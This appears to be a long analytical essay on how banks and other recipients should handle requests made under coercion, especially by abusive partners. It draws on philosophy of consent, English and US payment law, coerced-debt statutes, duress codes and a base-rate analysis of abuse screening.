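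On this account, consent under severe coercion is at most partially valid. It weakens the recipient's duty not to do the act but doesn't remove it. He also needs a strong independent reason, such as saving the coerced person's life, and even that reason wouldn't be enough without her consent. If the threat requires only that she say yes, doing the act wouldn't protect her, so he has no such reason and must not go ahead. In less serious cases, a sincere request can supply the reason. If a woman doesn't care whether she loses her vase or her teapot but asks a bystander to smash the teapot, he may do so, but he should leave it alone if she only says that he can smash it if he wants.

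So the recipient wrongs her even when he acts permissibly. One objection is that she may want to say, "I consented and you didn't wrong me", and on this account she can't. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that the usual view takes away a different option, that of consenting and still holding that he wronged her.

Kiener's discussion of *Tattoo* contains a stronger objection. If the tattooist has done all he can and the woman has asked for the tattoo, she can't reasonably resent him or demand an apology, which suggests that he hasn't wronged her. Bajaj and Tomlin try to show that someone can wrong a person for her own good. They imagine a traveler who makes a friend promise not to worry her parents. When she is in serious danger, the friend rightly tells her parents but still breaks a duty to her. The example supports their general point, but the traveler didn't ask her friend to break the promise,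 whereas the woman did ask for the tattoo. The tattooist might reasonably regret what happened, but it's hard to see what he should apologize for.

### Consenting to one thing rather than another

Enoch thinks people always consent to one thing rather than another, even if they don't state the alternative. In *Coercion*, Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy unless he pays. Goodguy consents to pay rather than be beaten, but not to pay rather than keep his money and stay safe. Which alternative matters depends on what Goodguy is entitled to, and from whom. Badguy owes it to Goodguy to leave him and his money alone, so Goodguy's consent gives Badguy no right to the payment.

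The bodyguard isn't responsible for the threat and doesn't owe Goodguy free protection. Goodguy consents to pay him rather than go unprotected, and that consent is enough to make the agreement between them valid. But if Goodguy sues Badguy for the cost of the bodyguard, Badguy can't defend himself by saying that Goodguy agreed to pay it.

Enoch uses the same reasoning to explain why knowledge matters in *Bystander*. A bystander who knows about the threat can take the money to satisfy Badguy, look after it and return it when the danger has passed. He owes this to Goodguy if it isn't a burden, and Goodguy never agreed to let him keep the money. Enoch also agrees with Millum that the recipient in *Cash transfer* should give the $500 back, but for a different reason. He compares the recipient to someone who innocently takes money he has found and then learns whose it is.

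One can fairly object that this account, like Gerver's, depends mostly on entitlements. Enoch acknowledges the similarity but replies that his version needs only the ordinary idea of valid consent, applied to a more precise description of what the person agreed to. This is probably the neatest solution to the puzzle, but it is less useful to the clerk, who first has to know what the bank owes its customer.

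The table compares the views on two cases. Some of the verdicts follow from what a philosopher says about a similar case.

| View | *Tattoo*: the recipient has no better way to help | *Pimp without pay*: pretending would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and Wertheimer | Valid; may act | No stated verdict |
| Millum | Invalid; may act | Invalid; must not act |
| Gerver | Valid; may act | Invalid; must not act |
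| Kiener | Valid; may act | Invalid; must not act |
| Dougherty | Valid because she asks for it; may act | Invalid; must not act |
| Bajaj and Tomlin | Partially valid; may act | Partially valid at most; must not act |
| Enoch | Valid as a choice of the tattoo over the beating; may act | Not valid as a choice of sex over pretending; must not act |

### What the clerk would need to find out

The philosophers mostly agree about what the recipient of a coerced request may do, so the clerk doesn't have to decide whether the woman's consent is valid. The more important questions are what the clerk knows, whether the bank gains, whether it can offer her something better, and what she wants done given the threat.

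Knowing about the coercion changes the clerk's duties. Millum considers the complaint that this is unfair to a recipient who stumbles on someone else's wrongdoing. He answers that life is often unfair in this way, since a passerby who happens to see a crime may have to testify. Like the American rule on third-party duress, a duty that depends on knowledge could discourage recipients from asking questions, unless they are also held responsible for what they should have noticed, as Kiener thinks they should be. But asking questions can also endanger the victim, whom Millum warns a coercer may punish for making others suspicious.

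A recipient can gain from the act without exploiting the victim, so the tattooist may charge his normal price. But Kiener's definition of exploitation is narrow, covering only demands that go beyond the coercer's own. It excludes a bank that knowingly accepts a guarantee a husband has extorted from his wife, because the bank takes only what he demanded of her. Kiener could still object if the bank had a safe way to refuse the guarantee. Enoch would count the bank's knowledge and benefit against it more directly, since a recipient who profits from a threat and does nothing about it starts to look like the coercer's partner.

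Millum shows what a better option might look like in medical research. A team studying the genetics of high blood pressure in rural Nigeria invites a woman to take part. She says her husband makes those decisions, and comes back a day later willing to join. The couple may ordinarily make decisions this way, or he may have threatened her. In the study behind the example, 47% of the married women in one community said they had asked their husband's permission, but we can't tell from this how many of them wanted to refuse.

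Millum thinks the researchers should learn how this couple makes decisions. If she doesn't want to take part but her husband insists, they could tell him that her blood pressure isn't high enough for the study. They could also fake her participation, giving her the usual payment and a Band-Aid where the needle would have gone in. They should enroll her only if they can't find an alternative that she would prefer and that would protect her from punishment. Deceiving him gives her a believable reason for not doing what he demanded, which a plain refusal by the researchers might not do. Some people will still object to the deception.

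The woman's wishes matter because she usually knows her partner better than the clerk does. She may know that he makes empty threats, or that he has carried them out before. The clerk should ask what she wants the bank to do given the threat, not just whether she wants the transfer. She may say yes if asked only about the transfer, even though she would like the bank to find an excuse not to make it. If she can't speak freely, Millum advises working out what she and the clerk would agree on if both were acting in good faith. That is sensible, but a clerk can easily get her side of the conversation wrong when imagining it.

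The clerk's decision is also harder than the one about the tattoo. The woman may need her savings to leave him, so losing them could make his next threat more effective, which an unwanted tattoo wouldn't do. And the clerk will seldom be sure that the threat is real or that there is no way for the clerk to stop it, both of which are given in the invented cases.

If she asks for the transfer in private, her fear is credible, and the bank has no safer option she would accept, then on most of these views the clerk may send the money. If the bank could easily protect both her and her savings, none of the reasons that justify the tattooist would justify sending it.

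### Refusal and complicity

The partner's threat is conditional, so a clerk who refuses in order to keep the bank out of the abuse may trigger the beating. The partner has no right to carry out the threat, and he alone is to blame if he does. The clerk still has to consider the risk, because the woman is the one who would be hurt.

Millum accepts that a tattooist who carries out the coercer's demand may be complicit in the wrong. He thinks complicity is a reason not to act, but that a large enough benefit to the victim can outweigh it, as he and Chiara Lepora argued in a 2011 article about doctors and torture victims. He also thinks the recipient of a coerced request may sometimes refuse, even if the victim would rather he didn't. A tattooist could refuse because tattooing someone under protest would compromise his integrity. A doctor has less freedom to refuse a patient, and researchers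 whose invitation led to the coercion have some responsibility to protect the woman from its consequences. A bank that holds a customer's money probably also owes her more than a stranger would.

Enoch treats complicity as a matter of degree. A bodyguard who pays Badguy to threaten people is plainly in league with him. One who does little to stop the threats because they bring him business is a borderline case. By this standard, a clerk is hardly complicit if he first looks for a safer option and sends the money only because a frightened customer has asked for it. A bank is more complicit if it keeps processing such transfers because checking them would cost too much.

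Gerver has also studied a real version of this dilemma. Oxford Talks' *Should humanitarian organisations help with coerced repatriation?* describes her work on refugees in government detention who want charities to help them return home. A charity that refuses may leave them in detention, but one that agrees may help the government use detention to make people leave. The charity has a better case for helping if it can't get them released and has told them honestly what to expect at home, and a worse one if it earns money from each return.

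The charity also has to think about refugees it hasn't met yet, since a government that finds detention effective may detain more people. Similarly, a bank that makes threats less profitable might protect other customers. Millum lets other people's interests count in deciding what is reasonable, so those interests could in principle justify a refusal. But the benefit to other customers is uncertain, and the woman at the counter could be beaten tonight if the bank refuses. A bank that wants to deter abusers should first look for a way that doesn't leave her to explain the refusal.

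## Delaying, refusing, reporting and undoing

Few customers get the chance to tell a bank about a threat in private. More often, the bank suspects something and the customer insists that nothing is wrong. By default, English law then requires the bank to make the payment.

### The duty to pay

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In February 2018 a fraudster claiming to work for Britain's financial regulator persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". On 5 March a police officer visited the couple and warned them she thought someone was defrauding them. They declined to cooperate with her, at the fraudster's urging. Over the next eight days Mrs Philipp went to her Barclays branch twice and sent £700,000 in all to the United Arab Emirates. Her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt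 with one of the receiving companies before. Barclays phoned her before making each payment, and each time she confirmed it.

She later sued the bank, arguing that it shouldn't have followed her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was defrauding her. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed her no such duty. Lord Leggatt described the duty to carry out a customer's clear instruction as strict, and said the wisdom of a payment is not the bank's concern. A customer who acts on a lie still intends the payment she orders. She can reclaim the money from the fraudster, but the lie doesn't invalidate her instruction to an innocent bank.

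Lord Leggatt distinguished instructions given by a customer from those given on the customer's behalf. If a woman's partner has authority to operate her account, or holds a joint account with her, and tries to empty it himself, the bank must check with her once it has reasonable grounds to believe he is defrauding her. But if he makes her give the instruction, the bank already has her authority and this duty doesn't arise, so a controlling partner can avoid the check by coercing her.

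The court left open one possible exception, from a 1978 Australian case. Perhaps a bank shouldn't make a payment if it knows something that the customer doesn't, and that would make her not want the payment made. That might help a customer who has been deceived, but a customer who has been threatened usually knows more about the threat than the bank does.

Refusing is risky for both the bank and the customer. In a New Zealand case that Lord Leggatt cited, a bank refused to pay because it reasonably believed that the payment would assist a breach of trust. It had no defence when the customer sued, because it couldn't show any actual wrongdoing. A customer who is acting freely may lose a house or a business deal because the bank guessed wrong.

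Yet stopping a payment helped Mrs Philipp. On 16 March the police told Barclays that fraudsters had compromised her account, and the bank froze it. Three days later she tried to send the remaining £250,000. The couple telephoned the fraud department and invented an urgent contract, but the bank kept the block in place. They accepted the truth only after a third police visit, on 26 March. The week's delay saved the money because it gave the couple time to find out that the fraudster had lied. A woman who fears her partner may learn nothing new during a delay, so it will help her only if she can use it to get help or reach safety.

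### Rules that allow a delay

Lord Leggatt thought Parliament and regulators should decide who bears the losses from such frauds, and they had already begun to. Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers payments by consumers, charities and very small businesses, but not international payments, so it wouldn't have covered Mrs Philipp.

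The scheme probably wouldn't cover a threatened partner either, because it requires that the money went to someone the customer didn't intend to pay, or for a purpose she didn't intend. A woman who sends her savings to her partner because he has threatened her knows who will receive them and why.

The government also gave banks more time to investigate, to help them prevent these losses. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the new power took effect on 30 October 2024 and applies where a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must have those grounds by the end of the next business day. According to guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, it can then hold the payment for up to four business days from the order, but no longer than it needs to make enquiries. Financial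 Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) notes that the regulations also govern how the bank tells the payer and make the bank liable to the payer, in practice for any interest and charges the delay causes.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* points out that the dishonest person can be the payee, so the power to delay a payment can still cover a partner who is receiving the money. But it is unclear whether a threat counts as "fraud or dishonesty" if he hasn't lied to anyone. Most people would probably call it dishonest to take someone's savings by threatening her, but the government designed the power for scams.

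FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, has had a rule since 2018 that expressly covers threats. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a firm hold a transaction or withdrawal if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer, including by "deception, intimidation or undue influence". The firm must immediately begin an internal review. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 if the review supports its belief, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court.

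The rule protects only customers aged 65 or over and adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a new Rule 2166, which would allow a shorter delay for customers of any age. The new rule would apply only to fraud, so a healthy 40-year-old woman whose partner threatens her might fall outside both rules. The request was still pending on 12 October, according to FINRA's regulatory agenda.

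| | UK payment delay | FINRA Rule 2165 | Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect third-party fraud or dishonesty | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer | Reasonable belief that someone is defrauding any customer |
| Longest delay without an official extension | Four business days from the order | 55 business days; 145 under the 2026 proposal | 10 business days |
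| Who must be told | The payer | Everyone authorized on the account and the trusted contact, within two business days, except anyone unavailable or suspected | The same people, in the January 2026 draft |

All three rules permit a delay without requiring one. The proposed maximum of 145 business days is nearly seven months. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), which proposed an earlier version of the changes, explains that official investigations often outlast the current limit. In a 2020 survey, 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Under the January draft, a firm could extend the hold beyond 55 days only if it had followed up with the authority and received no response, so a customer could wait months for her money because an agency was too busy to reply.

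InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes an industry group's objection to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. FINRA accepts that delays can disrupt urgent payments and make customers miss investment opportunities, but says it can't estimate the extent of these harms. It proposes adding to the rule its existing guidance that a firm restricting a whole account must let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. Access to such payments matters even more to a coerced customer, who may need money for a hotel or a lawyer.

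A short delay lets her tell her partner that the bank is checking the payment, which gives him less reason to blame her than if she had refused him. FINRA hopes that firms will use the time to talk to the customer away from the perpetrator's influence. That is harder when the perpetrator is not a stranger on the telephone but someone who lives with her. He may tell her what to say when the bank calls, split the next payment into smaller ones, or wait. He may also punish her if he thinks she tipped off the bank.

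### Telling someone else

Brokers can also contact someone the customer chose in advance. FINRA's Rule 4512 requires them to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a "trusted contact" when a customer opens an account. The broker can ask this person about the customer's health or possible exploitation, but the contact gains no power over the account. FINRA reports that 42% of investors in a 2024 survey had authorized a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Of those who hadn't, 81% didn't recall anyone asking them to. The 2026 proposals would let firms call the person an "emergency contact" and let customers name one for all their accounts.

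If a customer is acting freely, a call from the broker to her trusted contact, such as her sister, about a payment she meant to make will cause little harm beyond some embarrassment. But a coerced customer may have named the partner who is coercing her, either because she trusted him at the time or because he stood over her while she filled in the form. Rule 2165 lets the firm avoid notifying anyone it reasonably believes is involved. However, a firm may have good evidence that someone is exploiting a customer without knowing who, and it would then have to tell the partner about the hold and the reason for it. Asking customers for a contact who doesn't live with them would reduce this risk.

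Reporting to the authorities brings in people with powers a bank lacks. It took the police three visits to get through to the Philipps. But a frightened woman may have good reasons not to want the police at her door that evening. In a 2020 article, Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues analyzed a survey of people who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. Many had avoided asking for help because they feared that the person they told would have to report it, and most of those whose cases were reported said the report had made things worse. People call a hotline when things are going badly, so the survey may miss those whom a report helped. The findings are still a strong reason to ask an adult with capacity before reporting, unless someone is in immediate danger or the law requires a report.

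### Undoing a debt

If the money has already been sent, the recipient of the request may be able to get it back. Barclays first tried to recall the Philipps' money about two months after Mrs Philipp reported the fraud, and its attempts failed. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, she could still pursue a claim that the bank had acted too slowly. An unpaid debt is easier to undo, because the creditor only has to stop collecting it.

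In a 2012 article, the American legal scholar Angela Littwin drew attention to "coerced debt", meaning debts that abusers run up in their partners' names by fraud or threats. Ordinary contract law gives the victim little help, since an innocent lender can usually enforce the loan. By the end of 2024, at least five states had passed laws to change this in some cases: Maine and Texas in 2019, California in 2022, and Minnesota and Connecticut in 2024. Texas built on its identity theft law, while Maine's law deals with debt collection and credit reports.

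California's law sets out the most detailed procedure. It covers consumer debts incurred since July 2023 through duress, threats, fraud or undue influence, if the debtor is a victim of domestic violence or of elder or dependent adult abuse, or is in foster care. To make a claim, the debtor must send the creditor a sworn statement identifying the coerced debt, or the coerced part of it, with a supporting document such as a police report, a court order or a sworn certificate from a domestic violence counselor or other qualified professional. The creditor must then pause collection while it reviews the claim, and can resume only if it decides in good faith that the evidence doesn't establish coercion.

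If they still disagree, she can ask a court to decide, and must show that coercion is more likely than not. If she wins, the abuser is liable to the creditor for the coerced part of the debt and she is not. The creditor bears the loss if it can't collect from him.

California's rule is harsher on lenders than *Etridge*, because a lender can lose even if nothing about the loan was suspicious. The case for the rule is that a lender can spread the loss across its customers and a woman leaving an abusive partner can't. The partner's own liability should discourage couples from inventing coercion to escape their debts, at least if the partner has any money.

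Undoing coerced debts later places almost no burden on a borrower who is acting freely. Nobody delays her loan or questions her about her marriage when she applies, though she may eventually pay slightly more for credit. A coerced borrower has to live with the debt until she can collect the evidence, which she often can't do until she has left her partner. He may also retaliate when the creditor seeks repayment from him. California lets her withhold his name if she swears that giving it would probably lead to further abuse, but the creditor is then less likely to recover its money. Undoing the debt also doesn't restore savings he has already spent.

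### Signals the pressurer can't see

Someone who is pressuring a requester can usually see a delay or a refusal. A covert signal lets the requester report the pressure while appearing to obey. For example, some burglar alarms have a second code that switches off the siren like the normal one but also alerts the monitoring company. An intruder who forces the owner to disarm the alarm sees the same thing whichever code the owner enters.

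Pharmacies adopted a simpler version during the pandemic. Under a scheme the Canary Islands introduced in March 2020, a woman could ask a pharmacist for a "Mascarilla 19" (Mask 19), and the staff would call for help. In January 2021 the British government launched "Ask for ANI" (action needed immediately). Staff who hear the phrase take the customer to a private room, offer her a phone and ask whether she wants the police or a domestic abuse service.

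Pharmacy code-word schemes have to advertise the word to the people who need it, so abusers can learn it too. The schemes work mainly because a trip to the pharmacy looks innocent and may be one of the few a victim can make alone. They also depend on staff knowing how to respond. When the BBC tested "Ask for Angela", a similar scheme for bars, at 25 London venues in 2024, staff at 13 of them failed to respond properly. A woman who takes the risk of asking and isn't understood may be worse off, especially if her partner is nearby. By contrast, a customer who uses the phrase by accident only has to answer an awkward question.

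A private code avoids the publicity but has other weaknesses. In a 2008 paper on "panic passwords", Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner considered an attacker who knows that the victim has one real password and one panic password. He can demand both and pick one at random, which gives him an even chance of using the real one. Their remedy is to give the victim many panic passwords, so that she can reveal two false ones. When the US Federal Trade Commission studied emergency PINs for cash machines in 2010, including entering the normal PIN backwards, one concern was that a customer at gunpoint might fumble the code under stress.

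### Voting under someone's eye

Cryptographers have taken the idea furthest in designs for online elections, where no polling booth keeps a husband from watching his wife vote. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson set out the standard approach in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005). They wanted to protect a voter even from someone who demands her secret login or orders her not to vote. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

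1. The voter registers in private and receives a secret credential, a long random string. The authorities publish an encrypted copy on the electoral roll.
2. If someone coerces her, she gives him a made-up string or uses it to vote as he orders. The system accepts the ballot, and he can't check the string because the roll is encrypted.
3. When she is alone, she votes again with the real credential.
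4. After voting closes, several authorities shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots so that nobody can trace them. They compare the encrypted credentials with the roll without decoding either, discard ballots that don't match, and count the rest.

The coercer can see that the authorities discarded some ballots, but not whether the coerced voter's ballot was one of them. Checking is slow because every ballot is compared with every entry on the roll, which takes up to a trillion tests for a million ballots and a million entries. Later designs reduce the number of tests.

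The scheme fails if the coercer is present at registration or watches the voter until the polls close. It also fails if too few other voters cast false ballots. If hers is the only one, he will know it was hers when the authorities discard it. The scheme can also harm voters who aren't being coerced. If a voter mistypes her credential, the system can't warn her, because the same warning would expose a false credential, so her vote may go uncounted without her knowing.

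Estonia uses a simpler method in its real elections. Online voters can vote again, and only the last vote counts. A paper vote at a polling station overrides any online vote. A husband can still prevent his wife from changing a coerced vote by keeping her identity card until the election is over.

Any such scheme would be harder for a bank to run than for an election authority, because a coercer can check whether a payment has arrived but can't pick out one vote in a total. If the woman enters a panic code and the bank only pretends to send her savings, her partner will see within minutes that the money hasn't reached his account. The bank could tell him that the transfer is under routine review, but this is believable only if the bank often holds ordinary transfers for the same reason. As with false ballots, the cover depends on other people, so honest customers would have to accept more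 delays.

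## How often suspicion is right, and what error costs

A bank that delays transfers to protect coerced customers will also delay some for customers who are acting freely. Whether the delays are worthwhile depends partly on how often the bank's suspicions are right. Court cases can't show this, because most requests never lead to a dispute. Better evidence comes from doctors who ask patients about partner violence and from studies of bank staff and care professionals who look for financial abuse.

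### Four questions in a private room

*The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)* (Sohal, Eldridge and Feder, 2007) reports the answers of 232 women recruited in doctors' waiting rooms in Newham, east London, in 2003. In a private room, each woman answered four questions about whether, in the past year, a partner or ex-partner had humiliated or emotionally abused her, made her afraid, forced her into sexual activity, or physically hurt her. A yes to any question counted as a positive result. She also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about abuse, which the researchers treated as the truth.

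By that standard, 53 of the women (23%) had experienced abuse in the past year. Of these, 81% tested positive on the four questions (the test's sensitivity), and 95% of the other women tested negative (its specificity). Of the women who tested positive on the short test, 83% were also positive on the longer questionnaire.

These are good results, but the researchers excluded any woman who came with another adult, so we can infer little from the results about a customer whose partner is beside her. A woman who hid the abuse on both questionnaires would also have counted as a correct negative. The questions are also about the relationship, not a particular request, and an abused woman may open a savings account entirely by her own choice.

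Other short tests vary widely in accuracy. Feltner, Peat and colleagues (2025), in *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults*, reviewed the evidence for the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises American doctors on preventive care. In nine studies of tests for past-year partner violence, sensitivity ranged from 26% to 87% and specificity from 80% to 97%. Most of the accuracy studies in the review compared the test with a longer self-report questionnaire, and only one used an interview. The tests may work less well for men. In an emergency-department study of 53 men, two of the tests detected only 35% and 30% of psychological abuse.

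### Whether finding out helps

Feltner and colleagues found three randomized trials, with 3,759 participants, that compared screening everyone for partner violence with screening nobody. In the Canadian trial, a research assistant put positive results in the patient's chart and left the response to the doctor. Women who screened positive in the American trial watched a supportive video and received a list of local services, while those in the New Zealand trial received a safety assessment and information about referrals. Screening did not significantly reduce violence in any of the trials over the following 3 to 18 months. The Canadian researchers also asked women within two weeks whether the questions had harmed them, and found no sign of harm.

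The USPSTF still recommends screening women of reproductive age. Its *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse* (2025) explains that sustained support, such as repeated home visits, reduced abuse among pregnant women and new mothers, and that the panel extrapolated from those results to other women. Brief counseling generally made no difference.

A bank that spots a coerced customer and hands her a leaflet may therefore achieve little. But the trials measured violence over several months, and a bank can do some good just by stopping one payment.

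### What trained bank staff catch

AARP, an American organization for people aged 50 and over, has tested whether training helps bank staff recognize financial exploitation. Its BankSafe course teaches the signs through videos and games. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology evaluated a six-month pilot of the course. According to AARP, the pilot included 1,816 employees at 82 banks and credit unions, some of them in an untrained control group.

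According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), trained employees stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, or $865 per employee. Untrained employees stopped $54,384, or $70 per employee. The trained group also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents.

One case may account for much of the difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* mentions a customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. If the trained group's total includes that sum, the remaining cases come to about $385 per employee, which is still more than five times the control group's figure.

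The published results don't include the number of customers staff stopped by mistake. They count suspected exploitation, so employees who became suspicious of more people would also have reported more incidents and held back more money. They also combine coercion with fraud, deceit and undue influence. Next Avenue reports that a family member was the perpetrator in 70% of the cases where staff saved money, so staff weren't only catching scams by strangers. But family exploitation doesn't always involve a coerced request, since a son might use his mother's card without telling her.

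Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy surveyed 898 employees of Irish banks in *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse* (2019). About two-thirds had at some point suspected that someone was financially abusing a customer, but the survey couldn't show how many of them were right.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

*Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse* (Harries, Davies and colleagues, 2014) measured false alarms in a British experiment with 154 students of medicine, social work and related professions. Each student read 28 short descriptions of older people's finances and rated how certain they were that abuse was occurring. Half of them, chosen at random, then read online training on how experienced professionals judge such cases, and everyone rated 15 more. The correlation between the trained students' ratings and the professionals' ratings rose from 0.45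 to 0.71, compared with 0.55 for the untrained students.

This looks like better judgment. But Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014) then analyzed the same trial in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, separating correct detections from false alarms:

| | Abuse cases flagged, before and after | Other cases flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 67%, then 85% | 41%, then 44% |
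| Untrained students | 69%, then 69% | 44%, then 33% |

By the end, the trained students scored 0.76 and the untrained 0.75 at telling the two kinds of case apart, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the training hardly improved this ability and mainly made students more willing to suspect abuse. Harries and colleagues thought this trade-off was perhaps better than leaving more abuse undetected. Whether it is depends on how common abuse is and how much harm a false accusation does.

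The researchers judged the students' answers against the average opinion of 33 professionals, whom they had selected for their consistency. A description counted as abuse only if the professionals' average certainty was above 73.4 out of 100. If a student flagged a case that the professionals had rated at 70, it counted as a false alarm, so the 44% greatly overstates how often students would suspect an ordinary pensioner.

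Questionnaires for older people have mixed results too. Feltner and colleagues found a sensitivity of 94% for one used in emergency departments and 46% for another used with dental patients. *Measuring Utility of VASS Elder Mistreatment Screener* (Tuseth, Dong and Bergren, 2021) compared ten screening questions with a 56-item questionnaire among 3,157 older Chinese people in the United States. The ten questions identified only 35% of those who reported financial exploitation and wrongly flagged 13% of those who didn't.

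The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) is a checklist for social workers that follows the four factors in California's undue influence statute. Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it using focus groups with 33 workers and a pilot with 15. It is a sensible list of things to look for, but a pilot that small can't show how often its users are right. Testing that would require many cases in which someone had independently established whether undue influence occurred, and such cases are rare.

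Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*, describe one way around this problem, which is to measure a person's vulnerability instead of whether anyone has exploited them. Campbell and Lichtenberg (2020), in *A Short Screening Measure of Contextual Vulnerability for Financial Exploitation*, worked on such a scale using a community sample and people who had sought help after a scam or theft. Including known victims lets researchers test the scale against more certain cases of exploitation, but it makes victims far more common in the sample than among a bank's customers.

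### One coerced request in a hundred

Suppose 1 request in 100 is coerced, and a check flags 80% of coerced requests and 10% of free ones. These numbers are illustrative, but a check this accurate would compare well with many real questionnaires.

Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are coerced and the check flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 free ones. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged requests, about 7.5%, are coerced, so a clerk who treated every flag as proof of coercion would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

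If the bank runs a second check on the flagged requests, equally accurate and independent of the first, it flags 64 of the 80 coerced requests and 99 of the 990 free ones, so 39% of the requests flagged twice are coerced. But 36 of the original 100 coerced requests have now passed one of the two checks.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Coerced share after one flag | Coerced share after two flags |
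|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 39% |
| 1 request in 1,000 is coerced | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1 request in 20 is coerced | 30% | 77% |
| Each check flags every coerced request | 9% | 50% |
| Each check flags 40% of coerced requests | 4% | 14% |
| Each check flags 2% of free requests | 29% | 94% |

The share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Even a check that caught every coerced request would raise that share only from 7.5% to 9%, because false alarms would still far outnumber correct ones.

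The same effect applies to the four questions from Newham. A positive result was right 83% of the time there because 23% of the women had experienced abuse. If the rate were 1%, a positive result would be right about 14% of the time. In a worked example, USPSTF mistakenly gives the 83% figure for a population in which 15% of women have experienced abuse. The correct figure is about 74%.

Nobody knows how often bank requests are coerced. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* cites estimates that 5% to 17% of people aged 60 and over experience financial exploitation in a given year, but those rates are per person, not per request. If every customer made 200 payments a year, and 10% of customers were coerced into two of theirs, 1 payment in 1,000 would be coerced. The rate is presumably much higher among requests to move all of one's savings into a partner's account.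 A bank's suspicions will therefore be right more often if it checks only the kinds of request where coercion is more common. The House of Lords did something similar when it limited its precautions to non-commercial guarantees.

### How sure to be before acting

A 7.5% chance of coercion may be enough to justify a phone call but not a refusal. Let *p* be the probability that a request is coerced, *B* the harm that intervening would avert if it is, and *C* the harm that intervening would do if the requester is acting freely. On average, intervening does more good than harm when

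*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so the units can be arbitrary. Suppose that stopping a coerced transfer averts 20 units of harm, and that a short delay harms an uncoerced customer by 1 unit. The bank should delay if the chance of coercion is above 1/21, or about 5%, so one flag is enough. If a refusal does 10 units of harm to an uncoerced customer, the threshold for refusing is 10/30, or about 33%, so the bank would need both flags.

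But refusing may provoke the partner. If retaliation cancels half the benefit, *B* falls to 10 and the threshold for refusing rises to 50%, so two flags no longer justify it. If a delay provoked him as much, the threshold for delaying would rise to 9%, and one flag would no longer justify a delay. A delay also prevents less harm if the customer sends the same payment the next day.

At the other extreme, a precaution that burdens a customer who is acting freely by only 0.1 units has a threshold of 0.5%. That is below the assumed base rate of 1%, so the bank should take the precaution with every customer, flagged or not. The House of Lords applied much the same reasoning to wives' guarantees, although several hours of a solicitor's time is a larger burden.

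These values for *B* and *C* are invented, and people will disagree about them. But doubling or halving either one changes the threshold by at most a factor of two, while reasonable guesses about the base rate can differ tenfold. A bank that wants better decisions should probably start by following up a sample of its flagged requests to find out how many were coerced.

### When she has rehearsed her answers

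A partner who knows what the bank will ask can prepare the customer for it. Strangers do this too, but the preparation sometimes fails. AARP describes a woman in Columbus, Ohio, who asked her bank for $15,000 in cash, saying she wanted to buy her husband a boat. Callers posing as law officers had told her to pay the money to avoid arrest. The branch manager took her into a private office while one of the callers waited on the phone she had left in her car. She couldn't give any details about the boat, and after 20 minutes the real story began to come out.

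A coercive partner is harder to detect because he can supply true details. If the couple have been looking at boats, she can describe one. He can also wait outside or listen in. The USPSTF warns that a partner may overhear a patient's answers during a virtual appointment, and the same could happen on a call from a bank.

If coaching halves the check's sensitivity, from 80% to 40%, the share of flagged requests that are coerced falls to about 4%, below the 5% threshold for a delay. A clean result also becomes less reassuring, because about 1 in 150 of the requests that pass are coerced, up from about 1 in 450. Asking the same questions again won't help much, since a woman who has fooled one clerk can probably fool another. The bank would do better with evidence that doesn't depend on her answers, such as a change in who has been using her account.

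### Who gets wrongly suspected

The formula adds up harm across everyone, but a check's mistakes harm different people from those it protects, and those mistakes are not spread evenly. *Factors influencing decision-making by social care and health sector professionals* describes how experienced professionals judged invented cases of financial abuse. Each step down in the older person's mental capacity, for example from fully aware to slightly confused at times, raised the professionals' certainty of abuse by 7.7 points out of 100, with the rest of the case held constant. The person's age made no significant difference. Harries and colleagues' training taught students to give mental capacity the same weight as the professionals did.

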